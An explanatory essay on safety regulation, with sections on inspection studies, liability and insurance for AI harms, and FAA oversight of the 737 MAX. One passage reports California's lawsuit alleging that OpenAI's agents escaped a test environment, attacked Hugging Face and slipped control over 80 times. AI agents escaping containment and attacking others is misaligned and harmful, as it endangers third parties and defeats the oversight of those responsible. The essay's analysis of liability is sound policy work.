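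California's workplace-safety agency randomly selected some firms in dangerous industries for inspection between 1996 and 2006. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that the agency could have selected but didn't. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 2.1% to 17.7% for injuries and 8.3% to 51.3% for costs. The study used figures from insurance claims because inspectors often make firms keep fuller injury records, which can make injuries appear to rise.

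The study found no evidence that inspections reduced employment or sales, or put firms out of business. Levine (2012) told a congressional subcommittee that 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed by 2006, compared with 5.6% of the others. But the estimate for sales was consistent with a change of between -8.4% and +8.8%, so the study could have missed a moderate fall in sales.

The agency chose firms for inspection at random, but the researchers didn't have the list it drew from, so they had to build the comparison group themselves by finding similar firms. The US Department of Labor therefore rates the study's evidence of cause and effect as "moderate". The study also covered only single-site firms with at least ten employees.

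A larger trial studied inspections by the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). When a local office couldn't visit every high-injury workplace on its list, software chose at random which to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the trial's funder, covers 13,251 workplaces that entered this lottery between 2001 and 2010. In the analysis the researchers specified in advance, inspections reduced injuries serious enough to keep someone off work by about 4% over four years, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. If inspections had no effect, chance alone would produce a result at least this large about 7% of the time. The trial found no significant effect on sales, employment or business survival.

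In the published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) report a higher figure of 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years, a fall of 9%. The figures probably differ partly because OSHA later inspected about a quarter of the workplaces that had lost the lottery, so the simpler comparison understates the effect. Johnson and colleagues also calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces where inspections were likely to help most.

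Researchers disagree about how long the benefit lasts. Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, compared workplaces just above and just below the injury rate that put them on OSHA's main inspection list. In the first calendar year after the inspection cycle, inspections caused about a 20% fall in the rate of injuries that led to time off, restricted duties or a job transfer. They had no detectable effect after that. Levine found signs that the improvement in California lasted at least five years. Several older studies found no effect at all, although Li and Singleton argue that some of them used methods biased against finding one.

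Together, the newer studies make it likely that inspections modestly reduce injuries. This is fairly good evidence that many inspected firms had been spending too little on safety. Levine estimates, with many assumptions, that a California inspection saved about $230,000 in medical costs and lost output and earnings over five years. OSHA's inspections cost the agency about $3,400 each. Even a tenth of Levine's figure would be several times the cost of an inspection, though a full comparison would also have to count the firm's own spending on improvements.

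The injuries may not have resulted from a deliberate choice to save money. Levine attributes much of the saving, between $98,000 and $197,000, to lower costs for employers and their insurers. If most of that went to the employers, they had been neglecting precautions that would have paid for themselves. Inspectors may have helped by pointing out hazards that nobody had noticed, as well as by threatening fines.

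### What scandals can and cannot show

People who argue that firms put profit before safety often cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes or the fires in the Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s. Such cases can show how a firm came to make a dangerous decision, but not how common such decisions are. A single case is still enough to disprove the claim that concern for reputation always prevents them.

The number of disasters alone isn't enough to tell how many firms cut corners. Suppose an industry has 10,000 firms, and those that don't cut corners have no disasters. If 100 firms (1%) cut corners badly and each has a 10% chance of a disaster in any year, the industry will average ten disasters a year. It will also average ten if 5,000 firms (50%) cut corners slightly and each has a 0.2% chance.

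Careful firms have disasters too. In the first table of the previous section, a firm that spends exactly the right amount on safety still has a 2% chance of an accident. After an accident, investigators may well find a skipped check or an ignored warning, but they seldom search equally hard at firms where nothing went wrong, so they cannot tell whether the lapse was unusual. Judging by scandals can also make corner-cutting look rarer than it is, because a slow-acting harm may never be traced to the firm that caused it. Levine told Congress that there were moving stories of both regulatory success and failure, but no way to know how far they generalised.

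### The problem with evidence from regulated industries

The statistical studies avoid the problem with scandals, but almost all of them cover firms that already had to meet safety rules. Rose points out that market incentives alone determine an airline's safety spending only if the airline would choose to do more than the FAA requires.

The first table in the previous section shows how this can mislead. Without regulation, a firm that bears 60% of the harm spends $2 million on care and has a 5% chance of an accident, while a firm that bears 30% spends nothing and has a 10% chance. If the government required both to spend at least $2 million, both would spend exactly that. A researcher who compared them would find identical accident rates and might conclude that the share of the harm a firm bears has no effect on its accident rate.

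Airline deregulation and the sale of nuclear plants therefore show that competition need not reduce safety while a safety regulator stays in place, but they give little evidence of what would happen without one. Similarly, the inspection studies measure the effect of one more visit rather than the effect of having a regulator at all, because the firms that weren't inspected were subject to the same rules and knew that an inspector might come.

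The record of small commuter airlines is closer to a test of the rules themselves. These airlines had looser safety rules than the big jet airlines and many more accidents. In the late 1970s the FAA tightened their requirements for pilots, training, maintenance and equipment. Their deaths per million passengers fell by more than half between 1970–78 and 1979–85, which Rose regards as a dramatic effect. But accidents per departure at the established jet airlines fell by 54% over the same period, though their rules didn't change comparably. The two measures differ, but the comparison suggests that better technology or other improvements across the industry could explain much of the gain.

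An unregulated market would probably be more dangerous than these data suggest, but it is hard to say by how much. Regulation may also have weakened private incentives. Passengers who trust the FAA have little reason to compare airlines' safety records. Without the FAA, some of them might pay a private certifier to compare them.

### When the premise holds

The evidence supports the claim that firms tend to cut corners, though not that every firm does. The evidence is strongest for smaller firms under financial pressure. Large firms can cut corners too, but they can raise money more easily and usually face more scrutiny. A larger partner may also hold a smaller firm to higher standards. In the 1970s, for example, commuter airlines in the network of Allegheny, a major carrier, matched the safety record of the jet airlines, even though commuter airlines as a whole did much worse.

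Whether a firm cuts corners depends as much on the type of hazard as on the type of firm. An owner loses money as soon as a fault stops production, which may be why competition did not make emergency shutdowns at nuclear plants more common. Firms have less reason to prevent harm that falls on someone else and leaves production running, especially if it appears years later.

People may not recognise a danger even when they face it every day. *Occupational Safety and Health Regulation* (Shapiro, 1998) cites surveys in which between a third and a half of workers in occupations with high rates of disabling injury and illness said they faced no significant hazard. Those workers are unlikely to demand extra pay for the risk.

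Inspectors can miss hidden dangers too. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* warns that choosing workplaces by their reported injuries sends inspectors to many firms that comply fully with the rules. It also misses firms that report inaccurately, or whose hazards have not yet seriously hurt anyone. The paper proposes looking for other warning signs, including financial turmoil, and Rose's results support using that one. When disasters are rare, a clean record is weak evidence of care, so inspectors have to examine the precautions directly.

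## Could lawsuits and insurance do the job instead?

A firm that had to pay for all the harm it caused would choose the right amount of care without a regulator. Liability is meant to put firms in that position. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) proposes four tests of whether liability works better than regulation: whether firms or the authorities know more about the risk, whether a firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

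### Shavell's four tests

Liability leaves each firm to decide how much care to take, which is an advantage if the firm understands its own dangers best. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) gives the example of a tree that might fall on a neighbour's garage, a risk an authority would probably know little about. But a regulator may know more than firms about risks that take medical or ecological expertise to assess, and firms may underestimate those risks.

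**Ability to pay.** Suppose the firm in the earlier example, whose accident would cause $100 million of harm, has assets of only $30 million. The law makes it liable for all the harm, but a court can collect only $30 million. The firm is then in the same position as the earlier firm that bore 30% of the harm. Taking no care costs it an expected $3 million, less than any other choice, so it spends nothing on precautions. This is the judgment-proof problem, and Shavell considers it substantial because firms and individuals often cause harm that far exceeds their assets.

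A safety rule can correct the firm's choice, because the firm must pay for the precautions before any accident happens.

| Care that the rule requires | Chance of accident | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | $10m |
| $4m | 2% | **$6m** |
| $8m | 1% | $9m |
| $12m | 0.5% | $12.5m |

The regulator doesn't have to get the figure exactly right for the rule to help. Demanding $8 million of care by mistake would still leave society slightly better off than having no rule, but demanding $12 million would leave it worse off.

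**Likelihood of a lawsuit.** A firm with ample assets but only a 30% chance of being sued also expects to pay $30 million for an accident that causes $100 million of harm, so it too takes no care. Victims may not sue if they cannot trace the harm to its source, if the harm appears decades later, or if each has lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) explains that courts could compensate by raising damages. In this case they would have to award about $333 million, which works only if the firm has that much.

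Shavell cites estimates that lawyers, courts and the litigants' own time cost a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Liability creates these costs only after an accident, but a regulator also has to check on firms that never have one. Among 100 firms that each spend $4 million on care, about two a year will have an accident, so liability would lead to about two legal disputes a year, while annual inspection would require 100 visits.

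Shavell thinks societies have roughly followed these tests. They leave most everyday accidents to the courts but also regulate hazards such as dams, carcinogens and nuclear plants, which can cause more harm than their owners could pay for or harm that victims cannot trace to its source.

### Why using both is generally best

In Shavell's model, firms differ in how much harm they could do. Each firm knows its own potential harm, but the regulator knows only the distribution across the industry and has to set one standard for everyone. A standard that suits the average firm is too strict for the safer ones and too lax for the more dangerous ones. Liability adjusts to each firm, but it gives too little incentive to take care to firms that cannot pay damages or would escape a suit.

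Three firms are enough to show how the methods combine. They have the same choices of care and the same chances of an accident as before. An accident at the first firm would cause $20 million of harm, which the firm could pay for in full. An accident at the second would cause $100 million of harm, but the firm has only $30 million. An accident at the third would cause $500 million of harm, which the firm could pay for in full. The table gives the total cost to society, which is the cost of care plus the expected harm.

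| | $20m firm | $100m firm | $500m firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $2m | $10m | $13m | $25m |
| $4m rule alone | $4.4m | $6m | $14m | $24.4m |
| Liability and $4m rule | $4.4m | $6m | $13m | $23.4m |
| Liability and $2m rule | $3m | $7m | $13m | **$23m** |

Under liability alone, the second firm takes no care. Under the best single rule, which requires each firm to spend $4 million on precautions, the first firm buys precautions it hardly needs, and the third stops at $4 million when it ought to spend $8 million. With both methods in place, the rule makes the second firm take care, and the third spends $8 million because it fears a lawsuit. The regulator can then lower the requirement to $2 million, so the first firm wastes less. No combination reaches the ideal total of $21 million, because the regulator cannot tell the firms apart.

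Shavell proves that combining regulation with liability works better than either alone when the threat of lawsuits is weaker than it should be but still has some force. The best regulatory standard is then usually lower than it would be without liability. If the threat is very weak, liability adds nothing to regulation, and if it works perfectly, no regulation is needed. The model leaves out administrative costs, so the gain from using both has to be large enough to cover the cost of running two systems.

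### Negligence, strict liability and the compliance defence

Under strict liability, a firm pays for any accident it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. Courts usually apply negligence and reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

If courts make no mistakes and firms can pay the damages, negligence and strict liability both lead to the right level of care. In the $100 million example, a firm that a court expects to spend $4 million on safety will do so under negligence, because it then owes no damages. Negligence also works better when firms have limited assets. A firm needs just over $40 million in assets before negligence makes it spend the $4 million, compared with about $67 million under strict liability. The firm with $30 million still spends nothing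 under either rule.

A negligence rule has two weaknesses. A careful firm pays nothing for the harm it still causes, so its product is too cheap and there is too much of the risky activity. The court also has to work out how much care was reasonable and how much the firm took, whereas under strict liability it only has to establish the harm and its cause. Shavell gives research and development as an example of conduct that courts would find hard to include in a standard of care.

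In American law, complying with regulations is generally not a complete defence against a negligence claim, and neither is following industry custom. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 decision against a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo that was lost without it. Kierans and colleagues argue that American courts could therefore already use voluntary AI standards as evidence of what a reasonable developer would do.

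Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, explain why firms themselves might want clear rules. Courts sometimes blame firms that did nothing wrong, and the fear of this can keep useful products off the market. Suppose extra precautions would not make a product any safer. It has a 2% chance of causing $100 million of harm, it would bring society $5 million of benefits, and its maker would earn $0.8 million before damages. If courts wrongly blame the maker after half of all accidents, it expects to pay $1 million in damages, so it abandons the product. Society loses $3 million, the $5 million benefit minus $2 million of expected harm. A regulator that examined the product beforehand and declared it safe could reduce or rule out the damages, and the maker would go ahead.

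This argument depends on the firm capturing less than the full benefit of its product, and on the regulator being reasonably good at telling safe products from unsafe ones. If compliance barred lawsuits, a dangerous product that the regulator wrongly cleared would also escape liability. Schwartzstein and Shleifer conclude that compliance should bar lawsuits entirely only if the activity would benefit society even when firms were negligent, and should otherwise only reduce damages. They suggest that a complete bar might suit some drugs with very high benefits, but not cars or aircraft. The US Supreme Court has drawn the line differently. It held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that FDA approval blocks state-law claims over medical devices, but in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) it refused to extend this protection to drugs.

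AI developers could make a similar case for protection, since they are unlikely to capture all the benefits of their models. But to justify a complete bar on lawsuits, we would have to be confident that even a carelessly built frontier model does more good than harm. Schwartzstein and Shleifer also set aside the judgment-proof problem, which is much harder to ignore for AI.

### Applying the tests to AI

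A leading AI developer could pay for a $100 million accident, and Google's parent company could pay for a far larger one. But some of the harms feared from frontier AI, such as an engineered pandemic or a long power grid failure, could cost more than any company is worth. A developer worth $500 billion that caused $10 trillion of harm could pay for at most 5% of it. Small companies that modify open-weight models would run out of money much sooner.

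Victims may also struggle to prove who harmed them. A criminal could use several models in one attack, or run an open-weight model privately and leave no record with its developer. Even when the model is known, the developer can blame the company that built a product on it or the user who misused it. Nuclear law deals with part of this problem. Kierans and colleagues write that a nuclear operator remains liable for harm others cause if its own security was inadequate, and they want AI companies to bear similar responsibility. Harm is easier to trace when a chatbot gives dangerous advice to an identifiable user, because the conversation is evidence.

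Developers know more than regulators about how they trained their models and what their tests found, which counts in favour of liability. But they often cannot predict what a new model will do, and governments may know more about the terrorists or foreign agents who might misuse it. Kierans and colleagues also argue that secrecy about safety practices makes it difficult to establish liability once harm occurs. Strict liability would reduce this difficulty because victims would not have to prove negligence, but they would still have to show that the model caused the harm.

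The cost of running a regulator probably matters less for frontier AI than for ordinary workplaces, because only a handful of companies train frontier models and a regulator could inspect all of them. It would need scarce and expensive experts, but so would lawsuits over the same models.

Liability is therefore best suited to AI harms that are moderate in size and traceable. It gives developers much too little incentive to prevent the largest and least traceable harms, so some rules have to apply before harm occurs. Regulators' limited knowledge is a reason to keep those rules to a minimum standard that they can defend, because a rule based on poor information could resemble the $12 million mistake. Under a minimum standard, developers who know their models are unusually dangerous would still have a reason to do more than the rules require.

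### Insurance, and risks that nobody can insure

Compulsory insurance could make a firm with few assets take as much care as one that could pay for all the harm it caused. Suppose the law required the firm with $30 million to insure against the full $100 million of harm. An insurer that could observe the firm's precautions and charged only its expected payout would set the premium at $10 million a year if the firm took no care and $2 million if it spent $4 million on care. The firm would then spend the $4 million, because its total cost would be $6 million rather than $10 million. It would not buy this insurance voluntarily, since taking no care and going uninsured costs it only $3 million.

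An insurer can charge careful firms less only if it can see how careful they are. If every firm pays the same premium, insurance removes the reason to take care. Shavell explains that insurers usually respond by covering only part of the loss, so the customer still has something to lose. An insurer of AI developers would have to judge their precautions with few past losses to learn from.

The American nuclear industry combines compulsory insurance with a limit on liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each operator must buy private insurance, which was about $500 million per site in 2024. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors must contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion, where liability ends. Kierans and colleagues note that this ensures quick compensation for victims, but that the cap does nothing to limit the harm an accident could cause.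 The law in effect makes operators judgment-proof above the cap, so the United States relies on licensing and inspection to keep them careful. Kierans and colleagues suggest offering AI developers a cap in return for certified safety practices. This would reduce safety if getting the certificate were easier than maintaining good practices.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would increase liability instead. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that some disasters would be too large for any developer or insurer to pay for, so the threat of a lawsuit cannot deter developers from risking them. Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, in smaller cases where the developer also risked such a disaster. Weil would combine this with strict liability and compulsory insurance.

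Suppose that each year a certain kind of failure has a 1% chance of causing $100 million of harm and a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 million a year from the smaller accident and $10 million from the catastrophe. If the developer could not pay for the catastrophe, ordinary damages would make it take account of little more than $1 million of the expected harm. To make it take account of the full $11 million, a court would have to award $1.1 billion after the smaller accident, including $1 billion in punitive damages.

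The weak point is the estimate of 1 in 100,000. If the true chance were 1 in a million, the punitive part should be $100 million, and a court would have no record of past catastrophes to help it choose between the two estimates. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that they should rarely reach ten times the ordinary damages, the ratio in this example. The method also works only if smaller accidents come first and the precautions that would prevent them would also prevent a catastrophe. Even so, the method would give developers a financial reason to think about catastrophes before one happened, which ordinary damages largely fail to do.

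Some insurers are limiting their cover for AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and the start-up Armilla began offering policies through the Lloyd's market in 2025. These products mainly protect businesses against an AI system that performs badly, which is a much smaller risk than a catastrophe caused by a frontier model.

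### California's case against OpenAI

A lawsuit that the California Attorney General's Office filed on 16 November 2026 will test how far existing law can restrain a frontier AI developer. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI had removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and then tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. According to the complaint, OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but has refused to give full details.

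California relies on its law against unfair competition and on public nuisance, a doctrine that lets officials act against conduct that endangers the community. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The state also makes the externality argument in its complaint, saying that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from AI companies' "unsafe experiments".

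Other states have sued OpenAI over harm to people who use its products. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* describes a case that treats ChatGPT as a defective product. California's approach is better suited to protecting people who never used the product, because the state can act for them even if they never learn who harmed them. It also makes liability more like regulation. If the court ordered OpenAI to test its models differently, the order would work like a safety rule for one company, but written by a judge after an accident rather than by an expert agency beforehand.

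OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the incident OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. If other labs face the same problem, that would support both OpenAI's complaint of unfair treatment and the case for a rule covering all of them. It might not help OpenAI in court. The tugboat's owners were held liable even though they followed common practice, but theirs was a negligence case and this one is not.

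On 22 November Bonta repeated the accusation that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), but the case is at an early stage and the state has not yet proved its allegations. If it proves them, it will have shown that the threat of a lawsuit did not make OpenAI monitor its tests properly before the July attack. A large penalty or a strict court order could still make OpenAI and its competitors more careful.

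## How is aviation regulated, and what happened when checks were delegated?

The FAA, which Amodei takes as a model for AI rules, approves an airliner's design, the factory that builds it and each aircraft. It also licenses the people who fly and repair airliners. It can order changes or ground the aircraft at any time after approval.

### From design to service

The process starts with type certification, in which the manufacturer uses calculations, laboratory tests and test flights to show that a design meets the FAA's safety standards. This can take years. Boeing applied for certification of the 737 MAX in June 2012 and received it in March 2017.

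A manufacturer that modifies an existing design can apply for an amended type certificate. Under the Changed Product Rule, the FAA assesses only the parts that have changed and the parts those changes affect. The MAX was the 12th variant of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. The rule avoids repeating work on parts with a long record. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, concluded that the rule did not deal adequately with the combined effect of many changes.

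Type certification covers only the design. To build the aircraft in quantity, the manufacturer also needs production approval, which depends on quality control in its factories. Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, confirming that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. When the FAA cleared the 737 MAX 10 in October 2026, it amended the type certificate and updated Boeing's production authorization, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX-10, Triggering Safety Upgrade Deadlines* (2026).

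The FAA also licenses airlines, pilots and mechanics. An airline captain needs 1,500 hours of logged flight time, as Ouyang notes in *Stratospheric safety standards*. If a dangerous fault appears after an aircraft enters service, the FAA issues an airworthiness directive, which requires every operator to make a repair or change a procedure. If that isn't enough, the FAA can ground every aircraft of that type.

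### One in a billion

The strictest standard applies to failures that could destroy the aircraft. These must be "extremely improbable", which Sassofia (2024), restating the European rules, gives as roughly one in a billion per flight hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness traces this figure to an overall goal of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each can have only a hundredth of that risk, or one in a billion.

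No test could confirm such a low rate. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so even 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would take 114 years to fly that many hours. Engineers instead start with components whose failure rates they can measure. Suppose an aircraft has three sensors, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing in any hour, and it crashes only if all three fail in the same hour. If the failures are independent, the chance of a crash is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a billion.

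This calculation is only as reliable as the argument that the sensors fail independently. Suppose that 1% of sensor failures come from ice, a maintenance mistake or a software error that disables all three at once. The chance of losing all three is then about 1% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the one-in-a-billion target, and adding a fourth sensor with the same weakness would not help.

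Regulators don't rely on probabilities alone. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) told designers to assume that any single component could fail on any flight, however unlikely, and to make sure the aircraft could still fly and land safely. Its replacement, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes its methods as "acceptable means, but not the only means" of meeting the standard. A manufacturer can therefore propose another way to show that its design meets the standard, and someone with enough expertise has to judge that proposal.

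### Learning from crashes and near misses

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), not the FAA, investigates American air accidents. If the FAA investigated them, it would often be judging its own work, because it may have certified the aircraft, licensed the crew and directed the flight. The NTSB can criticise the FAA freely, but it can only recommend changes, and the FAA decides whether to make them compulsory. Congress developed this separation over decades. An early step was creating the Air Safety Board in 1938.

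Airline crashes are now too rare to reveal most hazards, so the industry also studies near misses. A pilot who has descended to the wrong altitude, for example, can report it to a confidential system run by NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the report. To encourage reports, the FAA offers what Ouyang calls "limited immunity", which lets pilots keep their licences after an unsafe act if it was unintentional.

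Airlines also analyse data from ordinary flights, looking for patterns such as aircraft approaching a runway too fast. Higgins, in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, describes how airlines, unions and government bodies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in 1997 and agreed that airlines would share safety data and not compete on safety. The agreement weakens one market incentive, because airlines cannot use their safety records to win customers, but it lets each airline learn from hazards that others have encountered.

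### How much credit does regulation deserve?

About 185,000 people have died in civil aviation accidents since powered flight began, according to Higgins, but flying has become far safer. In 1929, the worst year on record, there were 51 fatal accidents, which Ouyang equates to about 7,000 a year at today's traffic. Higgins puts a passenger's risk of dying on an American airline at less than 1 in 98 million. Disasters still happen, such as the collision between an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people.

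We can't say exactly how much of the improvement regulation caused, because there is no large, unregulated airline industry for comparison. Jet engines, better navigation and flight simulators all made flying safer, and airlines had their own reasons to want them, since a crash destroys an expensive aircraft. The first federal safety law dates from 1926, three years before the worst year, so regulation did not make flying safe immediately. Rose found that accident rates kept falling at much the same pace after 1978, which also suggests that steady technical progress caused much of the improvement.

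But better aircraft can't fully explain the American safety record, because airlines around the world fly many of the same models. The Joint Authorities Technical Review reported a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights. At that rate, American airlines, which operate roughly nine million flights a year, would have about three fatal crashes a year. Instead, they had one passenger death in more than ten years. Training, air traffic control and strict enforcement probably explain much of the difference, although American airlines also have newer aircraft and better airports than many others.

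Regulation probably contributes most by making everyone apply the lessons of accidents. Higgins gives the example of landing-gear alarms, which the industry developed after crashes to warn pilots who have forgotten to lower the gear. A careful airline might buy such an alarm voluntarily, but a rule also covers airlines that would not.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus's new fuel-efficient jet, the A320neo. The MAX would be cheaper for airlines to introduce if pilots of the previous 737 could switch to it without simulator training. In December 2011 Boeing agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required that training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so a training requirement could cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

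These details come from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation. The report also describes a countdown clock in a conference room, a cut of 2,000 hours in one type of electronics testing, and the rejection of a backup speed indicator, partly because of its cost and partly because it might lead to simulator training.

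The MAX's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a small wing at the tail. The MAX had two sensors that measured the angle at which the aircraft met the air, but MCAS used only one. Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. In 2016 it extended the system to low speeds and gave it more power over the stabilizer, but did not repeat its analysis of possible failures.

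Boeing relied on pilots to correct a false activation and assumed they would do so within four seconds, during which the stabilizer would move only about one degree. This assumption came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know what fault to expect, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support it. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic".

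The pilots were not an independent backup either. The same faulty sensor could trigger MCAS's dangerous movement and set off several other alarms, which made the problem harder for them to diagnose. In the earlier example, a single cause, ice, could likewise disable all three sensors.

Boeing's probability calculation had another weakness. Boeing classed one type of MCAS failure as "hazardous", a step below catastrophic, so its chance could be no higher than 1 in 10 million. To meet that limit, Boeing multiplied the chance of a system failure by 1 in 1,000, reasoning that the aircraft would rarely be in the relevant flight conditions. A system with a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing would therefore pass. The joint review concluded that the 1-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for proving that a system was reliable enough.

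### What the FAA delegated and what Boeing withheld

American law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to check compliance on the agency's behalf. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme. The FAA at first let Boeing's unit approve about 40% of the plans for certifying the MAX, and handed over more as the project progressed. It initially kept review of the MCAS safety documents, but later delegated that too.

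In 2013 Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA agreed. In March 2016, hours after managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

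At least four of Boeing's authorised employees knew about the ten-second simulator test. The rules did not require them to tell the FAA, and the committee found no evidence that any of them did. Boeing also discovered in August 2017 that an alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80% of the MAX fleet. It did not tell the FAA or its customers until after the first crash.

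### Two crashes

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A mechanic had installed a faulty refurbished sensor the day before. MCAS had also pushed the nose down on the aircraft's previous flight, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit realised the crew could stop it by cutting power to the stabilizer controls. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log. The crew on the next flight countered more than 20 activations before losing control.

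In December 2018 the FAA estimated that without a fix, the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It still let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing revised the software. Fifteen crashes over several decades would be about one every two or three years, so officials may have thought there was time to finish the fix. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, reports that the FAA's Boeing office started a review after the Lion Air crash but left it unfinished after the next crash.

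On 10 March 2019 a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX. The plane crashed, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two MAX crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

### What the inquiries concluded

The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG) found in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. The House committee concluded that the process itself was flawed, because a compliant aircraft model had crashed twice. The joint review also warned that a complex aircraft can comply with every regulation and still be unsafe.

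Poor maintenance may explain why a sensor failed, but it doesn't excuse a design in which one faulty sensor could lead to a crash. Some commentators blamed the airlines, and Lion Air did have a poor safety record. The European Union had banned it from 2007 to 2016, and investigators rejected photographs that supposedly documented the sensor repair because they showed a different aircraft. But three of the four pilots had each flown Boeing 737s for more than 4,000 hours.

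The House committee blamed regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the firms it is meant to restrain. It cited cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own experts. The joint review was less critical of delegation itself. Most aviation authorities delegate, because manufacturers have expertise that regulators lack, and the reviewers considered this safe if the regulator stays closely involved. The FAA did not stay closely involved with MCAS, and the reviewers believed that its involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

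In 2015, an authorised Boeing employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in 2016, an authorised employee raised concerns about faulty readings and repeated activation. Colleagues discounted the 2016 concerns, which did not reach the FAA. Boeing's procedures required authorised employees to try to resolve problems internally before going to the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of those who responded reported "undue pressure".

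Requiring prior approval therefore had not removed the information asymmetry. The FAA could reject the MAX, but it relied on Boeing's employees to report the problems that might have led it to do so. Hiring more FAA engineers would have helped only if they had seen the right documents and their managers had listened to them.

The grounding cost Boeing many times what it would have owed Southwest, so a safer design would have been in the company's own interest. This suggests that managers misjudged the risk or gave too much weight to the schedule, rather than simply expecting others to bear the losses. The FAA's rules did not correct this, because the agency accepted Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would react.

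### Reform and the return of delegation

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The act bars the FAA from delegating certain checks on critical design features until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour. It set up the expert panel behind the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, a review of how delegation works. It also increased the penalties for putting undue pressure on authorised employees, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The earlier penalties had been small. Boeing paid $1.21 million to settle two cases involving such pressure, slightly more than the discount it would have owed Southwest on one aircraft.

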